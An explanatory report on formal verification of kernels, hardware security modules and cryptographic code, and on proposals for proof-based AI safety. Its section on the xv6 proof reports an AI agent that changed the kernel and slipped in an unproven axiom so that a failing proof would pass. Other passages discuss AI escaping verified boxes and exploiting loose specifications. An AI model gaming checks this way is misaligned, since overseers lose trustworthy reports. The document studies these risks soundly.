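| Specification | a whole command, such as "sign this message" | |
| Implementation in Low*, a C-like language for proofs | the same command on bytes | solver-checked contracts |
| C program | the same command | verified translation |
| Assembly code | the same command | CompCert, a verified C compiler |
| Circuit with its software | one clock cycle | symbolic execution and an SMT solver |

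Only the lowest level includes time, and one command there can take tens of millions of steps. This level also has a finite stack, the memory area for function calls, whereas the stack in CompCert's assembly code is unlimited. A program could therefore be correct at the first four levels and still overwrite other data on the chip. The circuit proof catches this error because it compares the finite stack with the unlimited one.

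The top-level theorem states that the circuit returns the correct results and leaks nothing beyond what the specification allows. For a certificate signer on the Ibex core, the specification has 40 lines, while the implementation has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of hardware description. The trusted part also includes about 100 lines that describe how a well-behaved client sends commands and reads answers.

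Parfait's proofs use Coq, the language F* and a solver-based tool. An argument on paper connects them, so no single machine-checked theorem covers the whole system, as one does for the lightbulb controller. For example, no program checks that the definition of refinement in F* matches the one in Coq.

### What kept these systems small

An HSM in Parfait has no operating system and handles one command at a time. Its main loop reads a command, loads the stored state, computes an answer, saves the new state and sends the answer. Only the middle step calculates with secrets, so developers can easily make the other steps take the same time whatever the secrets are.

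The circuit proof for the certificate signer took 80 hours on the Ibex processor. The tool simulated about 300 clock cycles a second, with unknown values in place of the secrets. Ibex would run the total, roughly 88 million cycles, in less than one second at its normal speed. Athalye and colleagues simplified the processor by replacing its multiplier and removing a type of reset that their tools didn't support. They write that verifying out-of-order processors would need new ideas and techniques.

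Athalye and colleagues verified a particular program on a particular chip, rather than proving that the chip runs every program correctly. This makes the proof easier, but developers have to repeat the circuit check, which is mostly automatic, for each new combination of program and chip. To move both applications to another core, PicoRV32, they wrote ten lines of new proof in two hours, and the computer then needed 100 hours to check the certificate signer. Lau and colleagues object that such proofs do not show engineers how to design and verify hardware and software separately, which larger systems require.

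The verified device is also slow, producing 1.1 signatures a second, compared with 8.1 for the same code compiled with GCC and about 13 for two commercial products. Most of the difference from the GCC version comes from the verified compiler, which optimises less than GCC.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Outside such small systems, verified code runs next to unverified code. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined what happens at this boundary in three distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers. Machine-checked proofs covered the protocols of all three. Through code review and testing, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

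| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code between the protocol and the operating system | 11 | a duplicated network packet made the data inconsistent |
| Specification | 3 | a server could carry out one client request twice |
| Verification tools | 2 | the tools accepted a proof although the prover had crashed |

They found no bugs in the verified protocols. Chapar's proof was correct, but it didn't help with the duplicated packet because it assumed that the network delivers each message at most once. The unverified code used a network service that sometimes delivers a message twice, so, in the terms used above, S did not imply S′.

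These results are from research prototypes, whose developers had put most of their effort into the proofs, and sixteen bugs in three systems are too few to give a general rate. But the bugs' locations can help anyone with limited time decide where to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at the boundaries, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Failures below the hardware model

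Almost every kernel proof assumes that a program cannot learn the contents of memory it is forbidden to read. Meltdown, disclosed together with Spectre in January 2018, showed that this assumption was false on many Intel processors. Kernels used to keep their own memory in each program's page table, marked as forbidden to programs. According to the ISA, a program that reads such an address gets an exception and no data. The affected processors raised the exception, but only after using the forbidden value to start another read, which left a trace in the cache. A program could therefore recover the kernel's memory even if the kernel's code had no errors. Operating systems responded by removing nearly all kernel memory from the page tables that programs use.

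Rowhammer is a physical fault that software can cause. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. If a program makes the chip open one row many thousands of times in quick succession, cells in neighbouring rows can lose their charge. In 2014, researchers found this fault in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

On the eight-page machine, flipping the first bit of A's page-table entry for page 3 changes 011 to 111, which gives A access to page 7. A cosmic ray could cause this error by chance, and A's program can try to cause it on purpose with Rowhammer. In 2015, Google researchers used Rowhammer to flip bits in page-table entries and take control of a Linux machine.

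In *seL4*, Heiser lists Rowhammer, radiation and overclocking among the causes that void the kernel's guarantees. Rowhammer also affects AI hardware. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used it to flip bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 GPU, and one flipped bit in a neural network's weights reduced the network's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%.

A proof can take some faults into account. Common error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word and can repair any single wrong bit. Engineers can prove that the repair works and replace the assumption "no bit ever flips" with "at most one bit flips in each word before the next repair". Only physical tests can show how often a given memory chip satisfies the weaker assumption.

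### Four kinds of gap

Most of these failures belong to one of four groups:

| Gap | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong specification | it lets a server repeat a request | proofs of further properties, and review by people |
| Unmodelled hardware | memory order, Meltdown, Rowhammer | a more detailed model, or better hardware |
| Unverified neighbour | Chapar's network code | a proof about the neighbour, or a barrier around it |
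| Configuration outside the proof | a kernel built with an unverified option | a check that the installed version matches the proof |

The two tool bugs in the 2017 study are exceptions, because in those cases there was no proof. A small, independent proof checker is the usual protection against such errors.

A configuration error can undermine a verified system even when the code has no bugs. MITRE's *Utilization of Formally Verified OS (Micro-)Kernels*, which advises makers of embedded devices, warns that kernels such as seL4 have optional features that invalidate the proof.

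A correctly built kernel can still be useless if, as in MITRE's example, a designer puts all the software into one partition, because the kernel then has nothing to isolate. Two partitions with an unrestricted channel between them are not much better. MITRE recommends a separate partition for each critical function, with code that is itself verified or at least written in a memory-safe language. Verified parsers should check every message that crosses a boundary.

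### Unverified software on a verified kernel

The second remedy for an unverified neighbour is a barrier, which can make a proof about one component worth having even when the rest of the system has none. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of the programme's vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter's mission computer communicates with the ground, manages a camera and sends commands to the flight computer.

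Engineers put seL4 underneath the mission computer's existing software. They moved the camera software, which ran on Linux, into its own virtual machine and turned the most critical functions into separate components. Nobody verified Linux or the camera software.

Professional attackers then received full control of the camera's virtual machine and had six weeks to break out of it, but they failed. In February 2017, the helicopter was attacked in flight by malicious camera software and by a virus on a USB stick that a maintenance worker might have inserted. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its flight safely. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2021, DARPA invited participants to take over a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

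A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, since the attackers may have missed something or needed more than six weeks. But the isolation theorem gives a reason this attack failed, which is that the kernel offered no path from the camera to the flight commands. The theorem doesn't cover the camera software itself, so an attacker in that software's virtual machine could still switch the camera off or send false pictures to the ground.

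The method works when the critical function doesn't depend on the unverified part. The helicopter can fly without its camera, but a program that answers users' questions needs the model's weights.

The xv6 proof applies the same principle to ordinary programs. One of its application theorems covers a session in which the user runs unverified programs in a sandbox that restricts their system calls. If a verified program shares a pipe (a channel for passing data) with a sandboxed program, the proof assumes nothing about what the sandboxed program writes to the pipe or when.

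### Proposals to base AI safety on proofs

Some researchers want to extend this approach from ordinary software to advanced AI. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof can guarantee control over AI systems more capable than people. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program meets a specification written by people. A capable AI could write the program and the proof, and people would need to trust only the specification, the hardware and a small proof checker.

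Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems*, call a wider family of such approaches "guaranteed safe" AI. These have three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

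The guarantee can be a bound on probability, for instance that a forbidden effect has less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each year. It has the same form as the theorems about kernels, but uses a model of the world instead of a model of the processor. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that governments should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks such quantitative bounds, as they ban the sale of drugs that lack them.

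The proposals depend on several premises, and critics have challenged each of them.

Meltdown and Rowhammer are reasons to doubt that the hardware enforces the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest hardware that detects tampering and erases its cryptographic keys. This helps against physical tampering, but Rowhammer needs only ordinary memory accesses. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by a supporter of formal methods, concedes that an arbitrarily capable AI could probably escape from a formally verified box through side channels. It therefore treats verification as one imperfect layer of defence among several, and criticises earlier position papers for claiming more.

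In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) mainly disputes the assumption that someone can describe the world accurately enough for formal verification. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial conditions. He therefore expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

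A model of a DNA synthesis machine and its software is enough to prove that the machine never makes a sequence from a given list. Proving that it never makes anything that could start an epidemic would also require a model of how unknown organisms behave in human bodies and how people spread them, which nobody has. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a similar objection about biology, although the speaker welcomes verified software as part of a wider set of measures.

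Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions, because attackers will become more powerful and AI systems better at mathematics. He argues that if a system guarantees a property, a proof of it exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits. For example, engineers already design reliable bridges by following rules, and a formal proof would let anyone check that a design follows them without trusting an expert. He does not claim that formal methods can find the rules for every safety property one might want.

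That is a real advantage, but the proof then guarantees only that the design obeys the rules. Engineers know from experience with earlier bridges that such designs stay up, but they have no comparable experience with an AI more capable than any before it. Omohundro's reply is therefore most convincing for dangers that engineers already understand well.

Verifying a whole system requires someone to write down which effects are acceptable. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* argues that specifying human values as formulas would leave loopholes that a powerful optimiser could exploit. Omohundro would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than rely on several imperfect layers of protection. According to the essay, exact specifications will probably be possible mainly for pure functions, which calculate a result from their inputs and do nothing else. A sorting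 function is easy to specify, but a program that sends emails is much harder because its important effects happen in the reader's mind.

The proof can cover the AI model itself. Tegmark's talk describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. His group automatically extracted a Python program that does the same and proved in the verification language Dafny that its algorithm adds all numbers correctly. Unlike addition, a language model's answers have no specification, and there is no sign that a short program could produce them.

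Gross and colleagues (2024) proved how accurate tiny networks were directly from their weights. The networks had been trained to find the largest of a few numbers. According to *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, the effort required for the best proofs grew almost with the cube of the network's width, so a network a hundred times as wide would need nearly a million times the effort, even for this simple task. The essay considers this approximately a negative result and calls applying formal methods to the learned component a "nonstarter".

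One way to make the problem easier is to build only tools that answer questions and never act, but this works only if everyone uses them that way. *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls this approach unstable because someone will ask the tool for the best next action and write a short loop that carries out each answer. A proof about the tool doesn't cover the loop. Tegmark's proposed law is meant to deal with this, but people have to enforce it, and no theorem about a machine can ensure that they will.

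The 2025 essay keeps the part of the plan that needs no model of the world. An AI would be allowed to affect anything outside its box only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets its overseers' specification. The overseers would check the proof without having to understand the AI, but they would still have to write a good specification for each task and rely on the box. The author also wants to use AI to verify infrastructure such as SSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote computers, because plans for controlling AI depend on such infrastructure.

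### The machine and the world

Proofs about hardware and software can support AI safety without any of the harder premises, as long as the claims stay within the machine. The difference is clearest when several claims about one AI system stand side by side:

| Claim | What a proof would have to model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The program running the model can't access another program's memory | kernel and processor | proved for some kernels, with assumptions about hardware |
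| A computer runs only code that comes with a valid proof | proof checker, kernel and processor | possible in principle for a small computer |
| The model's output doesn't depend on a certain key | everything that can carry data to the model, including timing | proved for small devices such as Parfait's |
| The model never helps anyone build a weapon | chemistry, biology and the people who read its answers | no adequate model exists |

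The third claim is stronger than the claim that the model's output never contains the key. A filter that searches every answer for the key could be proven to work, but the model could still reveal the key by writing it backwards. Noninterference also rules out such encoded leaks. The simplest way to achieve it is to keep the key in memory that the model's program can't access, so that the proof depends on the page tables and not on how the neural network behaves.

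## What proofs cost and what AI agents have changed

The proof that seL4's C code meets its specification took 11 person-years, not counting work on tools that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 24 lines for each of the 8,500 lines of C. In *seL4*, Heiser writes that traditional methods for high-assurance software cost at least as much and guarantee nothing. He adds that such an effort makes sense only for software that many products can reuse.

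AI agents have since written much longer proofs in weeks or months. People still have to decide what to prove and check that the theorem matches what they meant.

### Why proofs by hand stayed small

Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. A likely reason is that every kernel call has to preserve every invariant, so a kernel with 10 calls and 10 invariants needs 100 checks, and one with 20 of each needs 400. Many of these checks are easy because the call never touches the data the invariant describes, but the proof has to cover them all.

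Changing the code also takes a lot of proof work, for the same reason. If the developers of the eight-page machine let guests share pages, the invariant that A's table contains only pages 0 to 3 becomes false, and they have to revise every proof that used it, including proofs about calls whose code hasn't changed. Sewell and colleagues' small change to how seL4 clears memory, described earlier, required nine weeks of proof repairs.

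### A Unix-like kernel in 102 days

Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write most of their proof about xv6, a kernel that was not designed for verification. Apart from fixing bugs, they made only a few small changes to the kernel, such as disabling unsafe code that helps students debug their exercises.

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
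| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 1.6 million lines |
| Lines of proof per line of code | 24 | 240 |
| Time | 11 person-years | 102 days |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Interrupts during kernel calls | at a few chosen points | at most points |
| Boot code and assembly | assumed correct | proved |

The 102 days include building MachCSL, the framework for the proof. If both authors worked on it full time, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a twentieth of the figure for seL4. They still laid out the overall plan, helped design the abstractions, and wrote instructions to the agents totaling about three times the length of their paper.

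The proof is so long partly because it is about machine code. The kernel compiles to 8,725 instructions, and the proof has to cover fetching each one, translating its address, executing it and possibly handling an interrupt.

It also has to justify the compiler's optimizations. At one point, xv6 divides the distance between two addresses by 360, the size of a process record. The compiler, GCC, avoids the slow division instruction by shifting the number right by three bits, which divides it by 8, and then multiplying by a constant that has the same effect as dividing by 45. In 8-bit arithmetic, for example, this constant would be 165. 135 × 165 is 22,275, whose lowest eight bits are 3, the same as 135 / 45. This works only for multiples of 45, so the proof has to show that the distance is always a multiple of 360.

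The theorem covers the exact bytes of the kernel, so even a small change to the source can shift addresses throughout the program and break many proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich consider it impractical to repair these proofs by hand, but report that agents do so with little help.

### What the console theorem promises

The theorem about xv6 describes what may appear on the console, depending on what the user types:

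| User's action | Output the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| types `echo hello world` | `hello world` or a listed error |
| saves the word `again` in a file, restarts the machine and searches the file for `a` | `again` or a listed error |
| runs an unverified program in the sandbox | anything until the next restart |
| overwrites the shell with `echo xx > /sh` | anything from then on |

The sandboxed program can still write to the console, so it could display a fake shell prompt. In all four cases, the kernel's invariants still hold, and the user cannot corrupt the kernel.

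This short statement depends on most of the system. The right output appears only if the disk contains the right programs, the kernel loads them correctly, and the file system survives a power failure at any moment. As with the lightbulb controller, nobody has to trust the intermediate specifications, because Rocq rejects the proof of the final theorem if a function's specification doesn't fit what its callers need.

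The theorem doesn't cover liveness or noninterference. It doesn't formally exclude deadlock either, although the proof makes one common kind very unlikely. Every lock has a rank, and a core may take a lock only if that lock ranks above all the locks the core already holds. If core 1 holds lock 3 and is waiting for lock 5, core 2 can't be holding lock 5 and waiting for lock 3, because lock 3 ranks below lock 5.

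### Ownership instead of interleavings

If two cores each perform ten steps, the steps can happen in 184,756 different orders. In the xv6 model, a single instruction consists of several steps, and devices run at the same time as the eight cores, so nobody could check every order separately.

Suppose the eight-page machine has two cores and its kernel counts successful calls to `map` in the variable `count`. To add 1, a core loads the old value, increases it and stores the result. If both cores load 5 before either stores its result, both store 6, and `count` is one too low. A lock prevents this. The lock is a number in memory that is 0 when the lock is free and 1 when a core holds it. To take the lock, a core uses an instruction that writes 1 and returns the old value in one indivisible step.

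Concurrent separation logic treats the right to use `count` as something that only one party can own at a time. The invariant of the lock is:

(lock = 0 and the lock owns `count`) or (lock = 1 and the lock does not own `count`)

A core that gets back 0 has taken the lock and now owns `count`, while a core that gets back 1 tries again. The proof allows a core to access `count` only while that core owns it, so the proof can treat the three steps of the addition as if no other core existed. To release the lock, the core must give ownership back.

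The same rules apply to interrupt handlers and devices. For example, the kernel gives the disk ownership of a buffer until the disk has finished filling it. A general theorem shows that if every part follows the rules, the result holds for every possible order of steps. The theorem also requires a proof that each invariant is true when the machine starts, which rules out invariants that can never be true.

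Programs outside the kernel don't have to follow any rules. For these programs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that each processor cycle either leaves the program confined to its own memory or transfers control to the kernel. The proof initially failed because RISC-V has an instruction that lets an ordinary program put its core to sleep. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt wakes the core, but they had to add the case to the invariant.

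### Testing the model of the computer

All these results depend on the model of the computer, including how it orders memory accesses. The model keeps a log of all writes. Each core has a position in the log, and a read may return the value at that position or any later one.

In the earlier example of two cores and page 5, core 1 erases B's secret number, 42, and then sets `ready` to 1. Here the log is:

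| Position | Event | `page5` | `ready` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 42 | 0 |
| 1 | core 1 erases the page | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | core 1 signals | 0 | 1 |

Core 2 starts at position 0. It can read `ready` at position 2 and get 1, then read `page5` at position 0 and still get 42. A barrier between the two reads moves core 2 to position 2, where it can read only 0 from `page5`. The kernel therefore needs that barrier even though this model keeps writes in order. The theorem doesn't cover chips that reorder writes, which the RISC-V standard also permits.

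To test the model, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short assembly programs on a VisionFive 2 (a RISC-V board), on a simulation of the open CVA6 processor, and in the emulator QEMU. Each program records its results in one page of memory, and they had to prove that the model could produce every page they observed. When several cores race to access the same memory, a program can give different results on different runs, so the proof has to give an order of steps that leads to each observed result.

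These tests check that the model allows what the hardware did, so they could show that the model forbids real behaviour. They can't rule out hardware behaviour that didn't occur during the tests. The tests of the disk and the console's serial port ran only in the emulator, because the board and CVA6 don't have the same devices.

### What the agents got wrong

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, in addition to the two mentioned earlier, which were in the RISC-V description and its translation to Lean. Some of the 11 were found when an agent could not complete a proof. For instance, xv6 let programs create files in a directory that another program had deleted, which could crash the kernel.

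The agents didn't always recognise such failures as signs of a bug. The function `ialloc` finds an unused file record on disk, marks it as used and releases the disk block that contains it. It then looks the record up again. It holds no lock in between, so the proof must show that no other core can free the record at that moment. An agent failed to prove this and tried two ways around it:

- It changed xv6 so that `ialloc` no longer released the disk block. Kaashoek and Zeldovich noticed because the agent had no permission to upload changes to the official xv6 code.
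- It added the missing statement as an axiom, which Rocq accepts without proof. An automatic report listing every axiom behind the final theorem exposed this.

The real cause was a bug in another function, `iput`. After they fixed it, the agent could complete the proof, although the proof was still difficult.

Rocq can't catch either trick by itself, because a proof may be valid even if it is about a changed program or uses an extra axiom. Someone also has to check that the theorem is about the right program and that nobody has added assumptions.

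Other failures only wasted time. The agents were bad at finding abstractions. When they verified the file system, they described the effect of every function in terms of bytes on the disk, and the specifications became so long that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. They completed them after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them introduce files and directories as concepts. Several times, an agent kept adding lemmas and special cases without getting closer to a result. The agents also struggled to decide which function should own which data, but were good at writing proofs once people had decided this.

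A project on Move, a language for smart contracts, divided the work in a similar way. Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof assistant Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey verified Move's borrow checker, which enforces rules about references to data. He produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, which would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled repairs and routine cases, but a person still had to come up with new proof strategies.

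*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents wrote 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code in Rust, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of Rust. The cost varied a lot with the algorithm and the AI model. At five dollars a line, verifying a program as long as the original seL4 would cost $42,500, but a kernel would probably cost more per line because its functions share so much data.

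### AlphaProof Code and Signal

In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). As in the xv6 proof, the theorems are about compiled code, here the `libsignal` library built for 64-bit Arm processors.

Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that agents first wrote definitions of Arm's instructions, memory, system calls and the behaviour of Linux processes. People and agents then drafted specifications of the cryptography. About 1.2 million lines of Lean check the reasoning behind the protocol, and another 5.3 million lines connect the specifications to the compiled code.

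The theorems cover secrecy and authentication, including after an attacker has temporarily gained access to a device. Signal keeps changing its keys, so stolen keys should not expose all past and future messages. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components are correct. The proof also relies on a description of Linux without verifying Linux itself, so a kernel bug could still expose the keys. By contrast, the console theorem in the xv6 proof covers both the kernel and the programs.

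DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the code it verified. To test the method, the team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and in both cases the system proved that the copy was insecure. Such a proof is stronger evidence of a bug than a failure to prove the code secure, which might only mean that the agents weren't good enough to find a proof.

The four weeks don't include all the preparation. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers benefited from earlier verification of smaller parts of the code. That work is part of Signal Shot, a public project launched in April 2026 to verify the protocol and the whole app. Google declined to say how much its proof cost.

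Tom's Hardware contrasts the result with "twenty years" for seL4. That figure is probably in person-years and includes reusable tools, which Heiser's figure of 11 person-years excludes.

### What remains scarce

DeepMind's researchers say they put most of their effort into specifications. "Once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove," they write, according to Tom's Hardware. If an agent wrote both the specification and the proof of `map`, it could leave out the rule about who owns which page, and every check would still succeed. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, compares letting AI write both the goals and the proofs to taking an exam you wrote yourself, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto*.

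People therefore have to read the theorem and everything it relies on. Experts reviewed every specification for the Signal proof, and the agents marked about 1% of the code for a second look. Libnanews puts the specifications and machine descriptions that must be right at about 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks, which is longer than the whole project took. The console theorem about xv6 is much shorter, but its reviewers still have to trust the model of the computer.

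Agents can write hardware models too, as they did for Arm's instructions, but a proof assistant can't check whether a model matches the chip. Someone has to compare the model with real hardware or with the RTL. For commercial GPUs, outsiders can compare the model only with the hardware.

Computing time also limits what agents can do, because they learn whether a proof works only by running the checker. Kaashoek and Zeldovich continually monitor checking time, since every slow proof delays all later work. Amazon's 250,000-line proof took half an hour to check on a laptop. At that speed, 1.6 million lines would take over three hours and Signal's 6.5 million lines would take 13, although speeds may differ between proof assistants. Su and colleagues failed to verify the small processor SERV because checking was too slow.

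### How far cheaper proofs can reach

DeepMind's researchers expect the method to spread to other critical software, such as medical-device firmware and power-grid software. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads much of the company's scientific research, suggests that banks could prove certain properties of their software, according to Infobae. Signal's technology chief, Ehren Kret, calls the use of agents to translate live code into Lean theorems "a major breakthrough", according to ETV Bharat.

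Chaudhuri is more cautious and says the method is a long way from covering all the world's software. Tom's Hardware doubts that proving everything would be a sensible use of resources. It also points out that a proof about Signal's encryption wouldn't catch malicious code elsewhere in the app that copied messages.

The results so far support wider use for small, critical components with precise specifications. The case for large kernels is weaker if effort still grows with the square of the specification's size, and nobody has shown whether it does for agents. If it does, the twentyfold reduction in effort suggested by the rough comparison of seL4 and xv6 would allow a specification only about four and a half times as long for the same effort, while Linux has thousands of times as much code as seL4.
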